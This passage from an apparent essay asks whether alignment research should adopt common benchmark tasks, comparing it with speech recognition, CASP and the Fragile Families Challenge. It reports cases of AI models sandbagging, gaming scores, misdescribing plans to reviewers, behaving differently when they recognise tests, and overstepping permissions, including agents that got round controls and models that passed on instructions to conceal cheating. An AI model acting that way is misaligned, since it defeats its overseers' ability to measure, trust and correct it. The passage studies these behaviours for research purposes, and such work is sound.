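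Some safety properties may really improve with capability. A model that knows more medicine gives fewer false answers about it, and patients benefit whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept this. They say that if a benchmark measures a desirable property and its scores rise closely with capability, more capable models will probably have more of that property. They object to people claiming credit for the improvement, and they conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that will not go away as models grow.

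They also point out that better scores of this kind do not make AI safer overall, because models that avoid more misconceptions also have more knowledge of biological weapons. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) illustrates the point with GPT-5, which someone might judge less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful designs that GPT-2 could not.

Safety scores may correlate with capability scores because the companies with the most capable models also spend the most on safety training. The two scores would then rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low or negative correlation doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is good. WMDP, for example, is a knowledge test with the scoring reversed, so a model can do well on it by lacking the knowledge it tests.

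Ren and colleagues go further, calling alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" that measurement should replace. They have some evidence, since benchmarks supported by similar verbal arguments turned out to have very different correlations. But a correlation doesn't show which property is worth measuring. The schools of alignment research disagree about that, whereas DARPA's managers could settle the equivalent question by deciding they wanted transcripts.

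Later work complicates these findings. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools and take actions, on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Three of the benchmarks covered the same 18 models and ranked them very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked first at not completing harmful tasks but last at recognising harmless records of agents' actions as harmless. The harmful-task benchmark counts a failed attempt as safe, so the model's limited ability may have improved its ranking.

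Whether safety followed capability depended on the measure, even within one benchmark. R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had a correlation of 0.71 with average accuracy on the two kinds of record, but only 0.16 with accuracy on the safe ones. R-Judge's official metric, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a fraction $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has precision $\pi$ and perfect recall, and scores

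$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

With R-Judge's 52.7% unsafe records this comes to 0.69, which beats five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues scored.

Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. With seven models, they found a strong trade-off between two of the benchmarks (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models they found almost no correlation (0.02). They ran each model only once, and Ren and colleagues tested only 26 models, so the moderate correlations in both papers could change with different models. Correlations above 0.8 are much less likely to disappear.

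*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 such benchmarks, finds that they cover many risks but that the methods are still immature. In several of them, agents recognise that an action is unsafe and do it anyway. This fits Ren and colleagues' data, in which knowledge of ethics rose with capability but good conduct did not. The field has plenty of benchmarks, but none whose ranking rival groups would accept as a measure of safety, as the speech groups accepted word error rate.

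### Auditing for planted faults

In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a model, and another team, which doesn't know what the fault is, tries to find it. The planted fault provides a known answer, which makes up for the lack of a correct transcript. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early blind game of this kind in 2025, in which teams searched a model for an objective its trainers had planted.

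Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, built a harder version with the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they hid their ability on certain tests, and a blue team had to identify them. The other models were harmless, and false alarms counted against the blue team. A referee enforced the rules and judged the answers. To win outright, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident about every sandbagging model and no more than 50% confident about any harmless one, and had to explain its evidence clearly.

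After 160 hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones as sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. The result is worrying for anyone who relies on such audits, but five models are too few to give a precise success rate. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time.

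Unlike most alignment tasks, this game had a referee with hidden answers. However, it had only one blue team, so nobody could compare rival methods under the same conditions. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made auditing a task that many groups can attempt. In *AuditBench*, they released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models not to admit these behaviours when asked.

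The benchmark's demonstration used an automatic investigator, built from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, with a different tool each time. After questioning a model, the investigator made ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any of them was right. The investigator ran 16 times for each pairing of model and tool, or 896 times per tool. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had a second model write a wide variety of prompts, raised this to 58.0%. One tool that altered the investigated model's internal workings to encourage honesty lowered it to 22.3%.

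Scoring complete investigations was worthwhile because some tools turned up good evidence that the investigator then failed to use. Researchers who tested only the tools would have overestimated them. The success rate also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour. With the best tool it reached 87% on one group of models, but the same tool made little difference on another.

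AuditBench has shared data, a clear score and published code for its investigator, which others can modify. But the list of planted behaviours is also public, so future competitors would know the answers. A referee could plant new behaviours and keep them secret, much as DARPA's organisers kept supplying fresh recordings. Even then, a tool that finds planted faults might not find those that arise by accident in ordinary training.

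### Automated researchers on ten known failures

The experiment that most resembles a DARPA contest used AI systems as competitors. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten failures out of small open models. They chose failures that researchers already know how to measure: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

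Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test items. They shared a leaderboard and a forum where they posted their results and code.

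For each benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

A model that rises from 40% to 70%, where 100% is perfect, has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean over the benchmarks, which is lower when progress is uneven. If a method closes 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 of three gaps, the ordinary average is 0.34 but the geometric mean is only 0.17. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. This rules out making a model safer by making it useless, which a simple safety score would allow. Starting each method from the same model also avoids most of the problem that Ren and colleagues described.

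Scores improved for all ten failures. For each failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on an extra benchmark that the agents had no information about. Chen and colleagues used Petri, a program that runs conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and found improvements in almost every case. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When an agent worked on only one benchmark, its methods did not generalize, which suggests that variety in the tests did much to prevent overfitting.

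All these checks used the same ten failures. For example, they tested a method for reducing deception on new deception tests, but not on any failure outside the list. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, because the people could not see a score and try again. The agents' best result also came from about 150 scored methods, while the people submitted only 30 ideas, about four for each failure. If both groups had drawn their scores from the same bell curve, the best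 of 150 would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four only about one. The comparison is good evidence that fast, repeated testing works, but weak evidence about whether the agents or the people had better ideas.

Starting the agents from human ideas didn't help them, but skipping the literature review seemed to hurt. In trials on sycophancy, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap with the review and 20.7% without it. The figure fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when they couldn't see one another's results. Each condition had only one run, so these differences may be partly luck.

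If they are real, they bear on the question of exemplars. The agents did better when they could study solutions as well as scores, and they tended to settle on whichever approach dominated the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on the same published idea of training the model on examples where it doesn't give in to the user. For power seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. So alignment research apparently does have some worked solutions that a newcomer can adapt. They address particular, measurable faults, and researchers can share them without agreeing about which dangers of advanced AI matter most.

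In a more ambitious experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit, against 72% for the model that Anthropic released. This test was weaker than the ones on small models because the agent had been improving its score on the same kind of audit used for the final result.

The automated researchers also cheated in ways that human competitors have. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In other attempts, agents prepared training data that imitated a benchmark, or misdescribed a plan to the automatic reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a detected cheat. The true rate may be higher, since the monitor can miss cheating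 and runs on the same model as the agents.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, explains why success on these tasks may not extend to the rest of alignment research. Much of that research involves vague questions whose answers people can't easily check. Automated researchers could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues cite this argument and chose their ten failures partly because benchmarks can check the answers. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of alignment will turn out to be checkable in this way, as sycophancy is.

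### When the system can recognise the test

A speech recogniser in 1987 processed a recording the same way in a test as in ordinary use. A current language model may behave differently in a test, because it can often detect that it is being tested. Its score then doesn't describe how it behaves in use. The model may behave better in the test than in use, or it may do something harmful because it has inferred that nobody can get hurt.

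Models are getting better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's documentation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate at which the model mentioned that it was probably being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. These rates are a minimum, since the model may recognise a test without writing so.

Li and colleagues measured the ability more directly. They gave 12 models a total of 746 records, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked several yes-or-no questions about where each record came from. Each record's score is the share of answers that point to a test. Their main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use, so guessing would give 0.5. The 12 models got between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three companies' model families,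 the newest model did best.

Asking a model whether a record comes from a test may bias it towards answering yes. Li and colleagues' measure cancels this out if the bias is the same for records of tests and of ordinary use, but they can't be sure that it is. They also found that the models were partly reacting to writing style. The identity of the model that had written a record of ordinary use explained about 11% of the variation in scores, and ideally it would explain none. They correct for some of this, so their finding that models can tell tests from ordinary use is fairly secure, but small differences between models are not.

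Evidence from inside the models is consistent with this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. Li and colleagues also cite several experiments in which researchers changed how safely the models behaved by altering the internal signals associated with this awareness. Recognising a test can therefore affect the result, though how often it does in practice is much less clear. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety scores may be optimistic upper bounds. It also distinguishes detecting a test from changing behaviour because of it, and a model may do one without the other.

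Benchmark designers can respond to some extent. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made a model more aware of being tested. Without this rule, an agent could have improved its safety score on the leaderboard by teaching the model to recognise an audit.

A system can also respond to a test by attacking the scoring. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating it means exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did about it:

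| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure is too low if the model could have done the tasks it cheated on honestly, and the 270-hour figure is far too high if it couldn't. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes several of the most informative long tasks. Speech researchers argued about whether word error rate was a good metric, but they never had to decide whether a recogniser's score was the result of cheating.

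METR was trying to measure capability, so the cheating was a nuisance, but in a study of alignment it would have been one of the main results. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was so open, because this suggests that OpenAI would also have detected something worse. It says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Fewer errors on an ordinary benchmark are good news, but on an alignment benchmark researchers would need separate evidence that the models had improved and not just become better at hiding their faults.

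## Whether alignment should adopt common tasks

Alignment researchers can look at how common tasks have worked in fields outside machine learning. Biologists have used one since 1994 to predict the shapes of proteins, and the method that eventually won led to a Nobel Prize. Sociologists used one in 2017 to predict how children's lives would turn out, but none of the participants predicted this well.

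### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The order of the amino acids determines the shape, but for half a century nobody could reliably predict the shape from the order. Biologists had to find the shapes by experiment, for example with X-rays.

Early researchers tested their programs for predicting protein structure on proteins whose structures were already published. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that even careful people may bias a prediction towards an answer they can look up. John Moult and others started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994 to prevent this. Every two years the organisers release the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public. Groups submit predictions, and independent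 assessors compare them with the experimental results. According to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, the assessors do not know whose prediction they are judging.

*Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula for one of the main scores, the global distance test. Let $P_d$ be the percentage of amino acids that the prediction puts within $d$ ångströms of their true position (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score is

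$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}.$$

If a prediction puts 10% of the amino acids within one ångström, 30% within two, 60% within four and 90% within eight, it scores 47.5. A group that gets the overall shape roughly right therefore gets partial credit and can see whether its next attempt is better.

Contestants did well from the start on proteins that resembled one with a known structure. They did very poorly on the others, as *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* recounts, and then slowly improved. DeepMind entered AlphaFold in 2018 and AlphaFold2 in 2020, and accuracy jumped both times. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who were on the 2020 assessment team, write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that AlphaFold2's models were often essentially indistinguishable from experimental ones. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared in the 2024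 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which Freiesleben and Zezulka describe as the first for benchmark-driven research.

CASP's share of the credit is hard to determine. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* holds that the success would have been impossible without both CASP and the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures on which AlphaFold trained. The archive was necessary because neural networks need examples. CASP's necessity is less clear, since it had run for 24 years before the first jump and the decisive methods came from a different field. But CASP did ensure that biologists could believe a company's claim of a huge advance on a fifty-year-old problem, because independent scientists had already checked the result on proteins whose structures the company could not have seen.

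The organisers have since moved on to harder targets, such as RNA and groups of proteins that bind together. A related project, CAMEO, tests automatic prediction servers every week, according to *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes*.

### Predicting the lives of teenagers

The Fragile Families Challenge was at least as well organised. It used data from a long-running study of families with a child born in a large US city around 2000 (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). Competitors received up to 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's first nine years, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job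 or taken part in job training.

The study's staff had collected the age-15 data but not yet released them. Competitors received the outcomes for half the families as training data. The organisers used part of the other half for a public leaderboard and kept the rest hidden until the end. They received 457 applications and valid entries from 160 teams, all of which had agreed to publish their code.

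The score compares a team's squared errors with those of someone who always guesses the average from the training data, $\bar{y}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the true outcome for family $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction. Perfect predictions score 1 and guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, 0.03 for job loss, and 0.05 or 0.06 for the other three. A score of 0.19 means that the typical error was only about 10% smaller than the error from guessing the average, because $\sqrt{1 - 0.19} = 0.9$. (The scores for yes-or-no outcomes are hard to compare with one another, as *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes, because eviction happened to 6% of the training families and job training to 23%.)

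A simple model with four variables (three facts about the mother and one about the child's situation at age nine) did nearly as well as the best entries and better than many others. The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, then interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. Some of the survey data were too coarse or wrong. Other information was missing, such as the friends and relatives outside the household who had helped one girl get better grades than anyone predicted. Some important events happened after the last survey that competitors could use.

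The Challenge gave sociologists a credible negative result, though no solution worth copying. People could have blamed a single team for failing, but the failure of 160 teams is much harder to dismiss. Researchers had published more than 750 articles using these data, and Salganik and colleagues ask how the understanding those articles seem to show fits with such poor predictions. The result still has limits. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that 4,242 families are few for nearly 13,000 variables, and that a study predicting hourly wages for people in their forties reached 0.53.

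Kuhn's requirement that a puzzle have an assured solution helps explain the difference between CASP and the Fragile Families Challenge. CASP's competitors knew a solution existed because an amino-acid sequence determines a protein's shape. In the Fragile Families Challenge, nobody knew whether nine years of survey answers held enough information to predict how a teenager's life would turn out.

### What a common task needs

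The comparison is not entirely fair, because CASP's first big jump came in its thirteenth round and the Challenge had only one round. Two contests can't prove a general rule, but together with DARPA's speech evaluations they suggest five conditions that make a common task more likely to succeed.

| Condition | Speech recognition | Protein structure | Life outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers don't depend on any competitor's theory | Human transcripts | Laboratory measurements | Families' own reports |
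| The test stays hidden | New recordings for each evaluation | New structures in each round | An unreleased survey |
| Partial progress is useful | People can search a rough transcript | A rough model can show the overall shape | Hardly, since four facts did almost as well |
| People can tolerate failures | Someone corrects the word | An experiment reveals the mistake | Yes in a contest, but not if an agency acts on them |
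| The object of study is passive | A recording never changes | A molecule ignores the assessors | The outcomes were already on record |

Alignment meets the first condition only for narrow faults. A researcher who plants a fault in a model knows what an auditor should find, and anyone can count how often a model gives in to a user who is wrong. No laboratory can measure whether a system generally pursues what people intend. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who tried a model on long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not captured. A referee cannot write a test with withheld answers for a failure that nobody has anticipated.

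Hidden tests for alignment are possible but take a lot of work, because a referee would have to keep inventing new ones. CASP gets new tests with almost no extra work, since laboratories determine protein structures for their own purposes.

Alignment does worst on passivity because current models can often recognise a test and may behave differently as a result, whereas a protein folds the same way whether or not it is part of a contest.

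### How far a falling failure rate goes

The remaining two conditions, useful partial progress and tolerable failures, depend on what kind of failure is at issue. Suppose an AI agent does something its user has forbidden in 10% of its tasks, and researchers reduce that rate by a fifth every year. This is the sort of steady improvement that Liberman saw in speech recognition. After $t$ years the rate is

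$$p_t = 0.10 \times 0.8^t,$$

which after ten years comes to 0.0107, or about 1.1%. That is still some 10,700 failures per million uses. Getting down to one per million would take about 52 years.

Liberman also found that error rates approach a floor. If the floor here were 1%, the rate after ten years would be about 2%, or 19,700 failures per million. People would probably also use the agent more as it improved. If use doubled every year, failures would grow by 60% a year even as the rate fell by a fifth each year.

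This would be excellent progress on flattery or wrong dates, because each failure does limited harm and users get most of the benefit long before the rate reaches zero. It would be hopelessly inadequate for failures like the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents got around the company's controls and together attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. One such failure per million uses might be too many. The example exaggerates in one respect, because benchmarks often try to provoke failures, so a 10% failure rate on a test may correspond to a much lower rate in ordinary use.

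Even a perfect score may not show that failures are rare enough. If a model fails with probability $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$, which is about 5% when $p$ is $3/n$. A model that passes all of 1,000 tests could therefore still have a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 per million. To be reasonably sure that the rate was below one per million, a referee would need about three million tests without a failure, and would have to assume that the model behaves the same way outside the tests.

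### The case for adoption

Funders of alignment research today are in much the same position as DARPA's managers in the 1980s. They can read papers and listen to talks, but they have no common measure of progress. Governments have the same difficulty with AI companies. InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for international technical standards, with common ways of measuring capabilities, risks and the adequacy of safeguards. Each government would decide whether to write the standards into law, and OpenAI does not want them to become a licensing system.

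Companies already act on their own alignment scores. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi's post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which the company's head of safety systems explains that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to continue without the user's permission. Such tests can therefore be good enough to stop a release, but outsiders could not have made the comparison or checked whether a rival's model would have passed.

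Shared tests could also make caution less of a competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a later OpenAI post, reports the company's argument that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. If every developer had to pass the same check before going further, each would know what its rivals were required to do. According to the summary, OpenAI left open where the threshold should be and how a developer would pass. Anyone designing a common task would have to settle both questions first.

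Newcomers would benefit too. At present, someone with an idea about alignment may need an established researcher to tell them whether it is any good, and established researchers disagree. With a common task, they could test it themselves. The Fragile Families Challenge attracted people from many fields and career stages, and many teams used methods that sociologists rarely try. None of them succeeded, but this was clearly not due to a lack of participants.

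Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has made the most sustained argument for measurement. In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts, he and Thomas Woodside argued that metrics and datasets influence what machine-learning researchers work on. It follows that someone who wants more safety research should build metrics and datasets for safety. The Center later ran SafeBench, a competition with $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* similarly states that quantified risks help set the direction and priorities of research.

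The history of machine learning supports the claim that metrics steer research, but whether they steer it in a useful direction depends on the metric. The Center's own researchers found that about half of the popular safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability.

### The case against

The main objection is that alignment researchers would commit to a metric before they understand the problem. In 2022, Adam Shimi argued on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, that alignment researchers cannot take for granted the regularities that make the standard methods of other sciences work. Cameron Berg, also writing on the forum that year, proposed to build a paradigm by working through a series of questions, starting with what kind of learning system an advanced AI will be, then what could go wrong with it, and then how people might control it. In this order, researchers would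 have to answer the earlier questions, which they haven't yet done, before they could score methods of control.

As it stands, this objection would also rule out common tasks that worked. Biologists did not understand how proteins fold when they started CASP, and AlphaFold succeeded without explaining it. DARPA's engineers had no agreed theory of language. But both groups agreed on what a right answer looked like. The objection is therefore much weaker for sycophancy, where people can largely agree on what counts as a failure, than for deciding whether a system more capable than its supervisors can be trusted with a laboratory. OpenAI's experience with long-running models suggests that even the list of failures is incomplete, so a metric fixed in 2025 would have missed some that mattered by 2026.

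A second worry is that a dominant metric would push the field towards one school while the schools still disagree for good reasons. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite Dehghani and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that a single dominant benchmark favours methods that already suit its quirks. A leaderboard for good behaviour would reward people who train models to behave well, but not those who study how models work inside or show that a popular approach is bound to fail. If Koch and Peterson are right about how machine learning became a monoculture, the unrewarded approaches might lose most of their researchers. Losing some good ideas for a decade or two was tolerable in speech recognition, but if the alignment field bet on the wrong approach, it might not get the chance to go back.

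Some measurements also lose their value once people train systems to do well on them. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and people can read it for signs of cheating. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports OpenAI's advice that the automatic graders used in training should not see this reasoning, because models might learn to keep things out of it. The same danger would arise if companies competed on how easy their models are to monitor, since the easiest way to top that leaderboard might be a model that writes reassuring things. Yet the article, an AI-assisted summary, reports that OpenAI wants the first shared safety check to measure how easy models are to monitor. A pass-or-fail check creates less pressure than a ranking, but still some.

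### Shared examples without a ranking

Alignment researchers could share worked examples without agreeing on how to score them. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports on individual cases of AI misbehaviour and promised more, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. In one case, an unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI and conceal cheating. Researchers who disagree about what causes such behaviour can still study the same case.

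A report of a failure only presents a problem, though, and the students Kuhn described learned from solutions. OpenAI's account of its long-running model is closer to an exemplar. After seeing the failures, its staff suspended access and built new tests based on them. They then improved the training, began to monitor whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. Another company could try the same steps on a different model, but it could not rerun OpenAI's work because the model is private.

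Deliberately flawed models fill that gap. Anyone can download the 56 models in AuditBench and practise finding what is wrong with them, much as medical students practise on actors who pretend to be ill. Researchers still need to work on models with unplanned flaws at some point, because the deliberately flawed ones have only the flaws that somebody thought to include.

Shared examples answer the objection about premature metrics, because a field can collect them while it is still arguing about what to measure. But they do little for accountability. OpenAI warned that its six reports don't show how often models misbehave, so a funder couldn't use them to tell whether the problem was getting better or worse. The Standard also notes that the company acknowledged some incidents only after other people reported them. A company that chooses which cases to publish may leave out the ones outsiders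 would learn most from.

### Better tests

Fresh hidden tests would answer a different objection, that competitors learn the test instead of the task. In a contest modelled on CASP, a referee might train a set of models every six months, some with new faults and some without. Several teams would get the same models and the same amount of time, and estimate how likely each fault is. The referee would then score the answers and publish the faults and the best methods. This would add rival teams to the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game and secrecy to AuditBench.

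Such a contest would score the auditing method rather than the model. That helps with passivity, because a method for finding faults does not try to influence the result. The audited model might still recognise the audit and behave well, but a good auditing method should be able to find its faults anyway, and the referee could include models trained to behave this way.

Adjusting safety scores for capability addresses safetywashing. Suppose model A scores 90 on a safety test when its capability predicts 92, and model B, which is less capable, scores 80 when its capability predicts 70. B's developers have the better claim to have found a useful technique. But a customer who wants fewer failures should choose A, if the test measures the failures the customer cares about. The adjusted score should therefore be used to award research prizes but not to decide which model to deploy.

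### Safety cases

None of these tests would show by itself that a system is safe enough to use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power ask for a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) rests on the idea that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. Anthropic, which has published sketches of such arguments for AI, doubts that anyone can guarantee safety mathematically. It would like a clear, checkable argument that ideally puts a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

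In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft would be difficult, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI also asks developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set thresholds that would block further work. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines apply only to this stage of training, not to use of the finished model. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before moving a model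 from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

A safety case can deal with rare and serious failures better than a benchmark can, because it doesn't rely on the model alone. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous in one task in 1,000, a monitor misses one attempt in 100, and a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) fails to contain one in 100. If these failures are independent, harm results from

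$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

of tasks. That is far below anything a test of the model could establish. But a model clever enough to fool the monitor may also be clever enough to escape. If half of the attempts that the monitor misses also get out of the sandbox, the risk is one in 200,000, or fifty times higher. Someone who writes a safety case has to defend the assumption of independence openly, while a leaderboard leaves readers to make such assumptions for themselves. This is the same discipline that Freiesleben and Zezulka want for benchmark scores in general.

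Writing the argument down can also guide research. *Safety Cases Explained* suggests that even a rough sketch will expose gaps and hidden assumptions. If nobody has measured how often the monitor and the sandbox fail together, for example, a researcher has a definite problem to work on without the whole field having to adopt one metric.

The weakness of safety cases is that they depend on reviewers' judgment. Each company writes its argument differently, so safety cases are hard to compare, and a well-written one may persuade reviewers who lack the time or knowledge to find its flaws. DARPA adopted common testing to escape this situation. OpenAI's reviewers are its own safety advisers and a committee of its foundation's board. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, but a body founded by the companies would need to show that it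 could rule against one of them.

Common tasks could help reviewers check safety cases. If a company claims in a safety case that its monitor misses one attack in 100, outside teams could compete to get attacks past it, using methods the company has not seen. Reviewers would then no longer have to take the company's word for the miss rate, though the result would not settle whether the system is safe.
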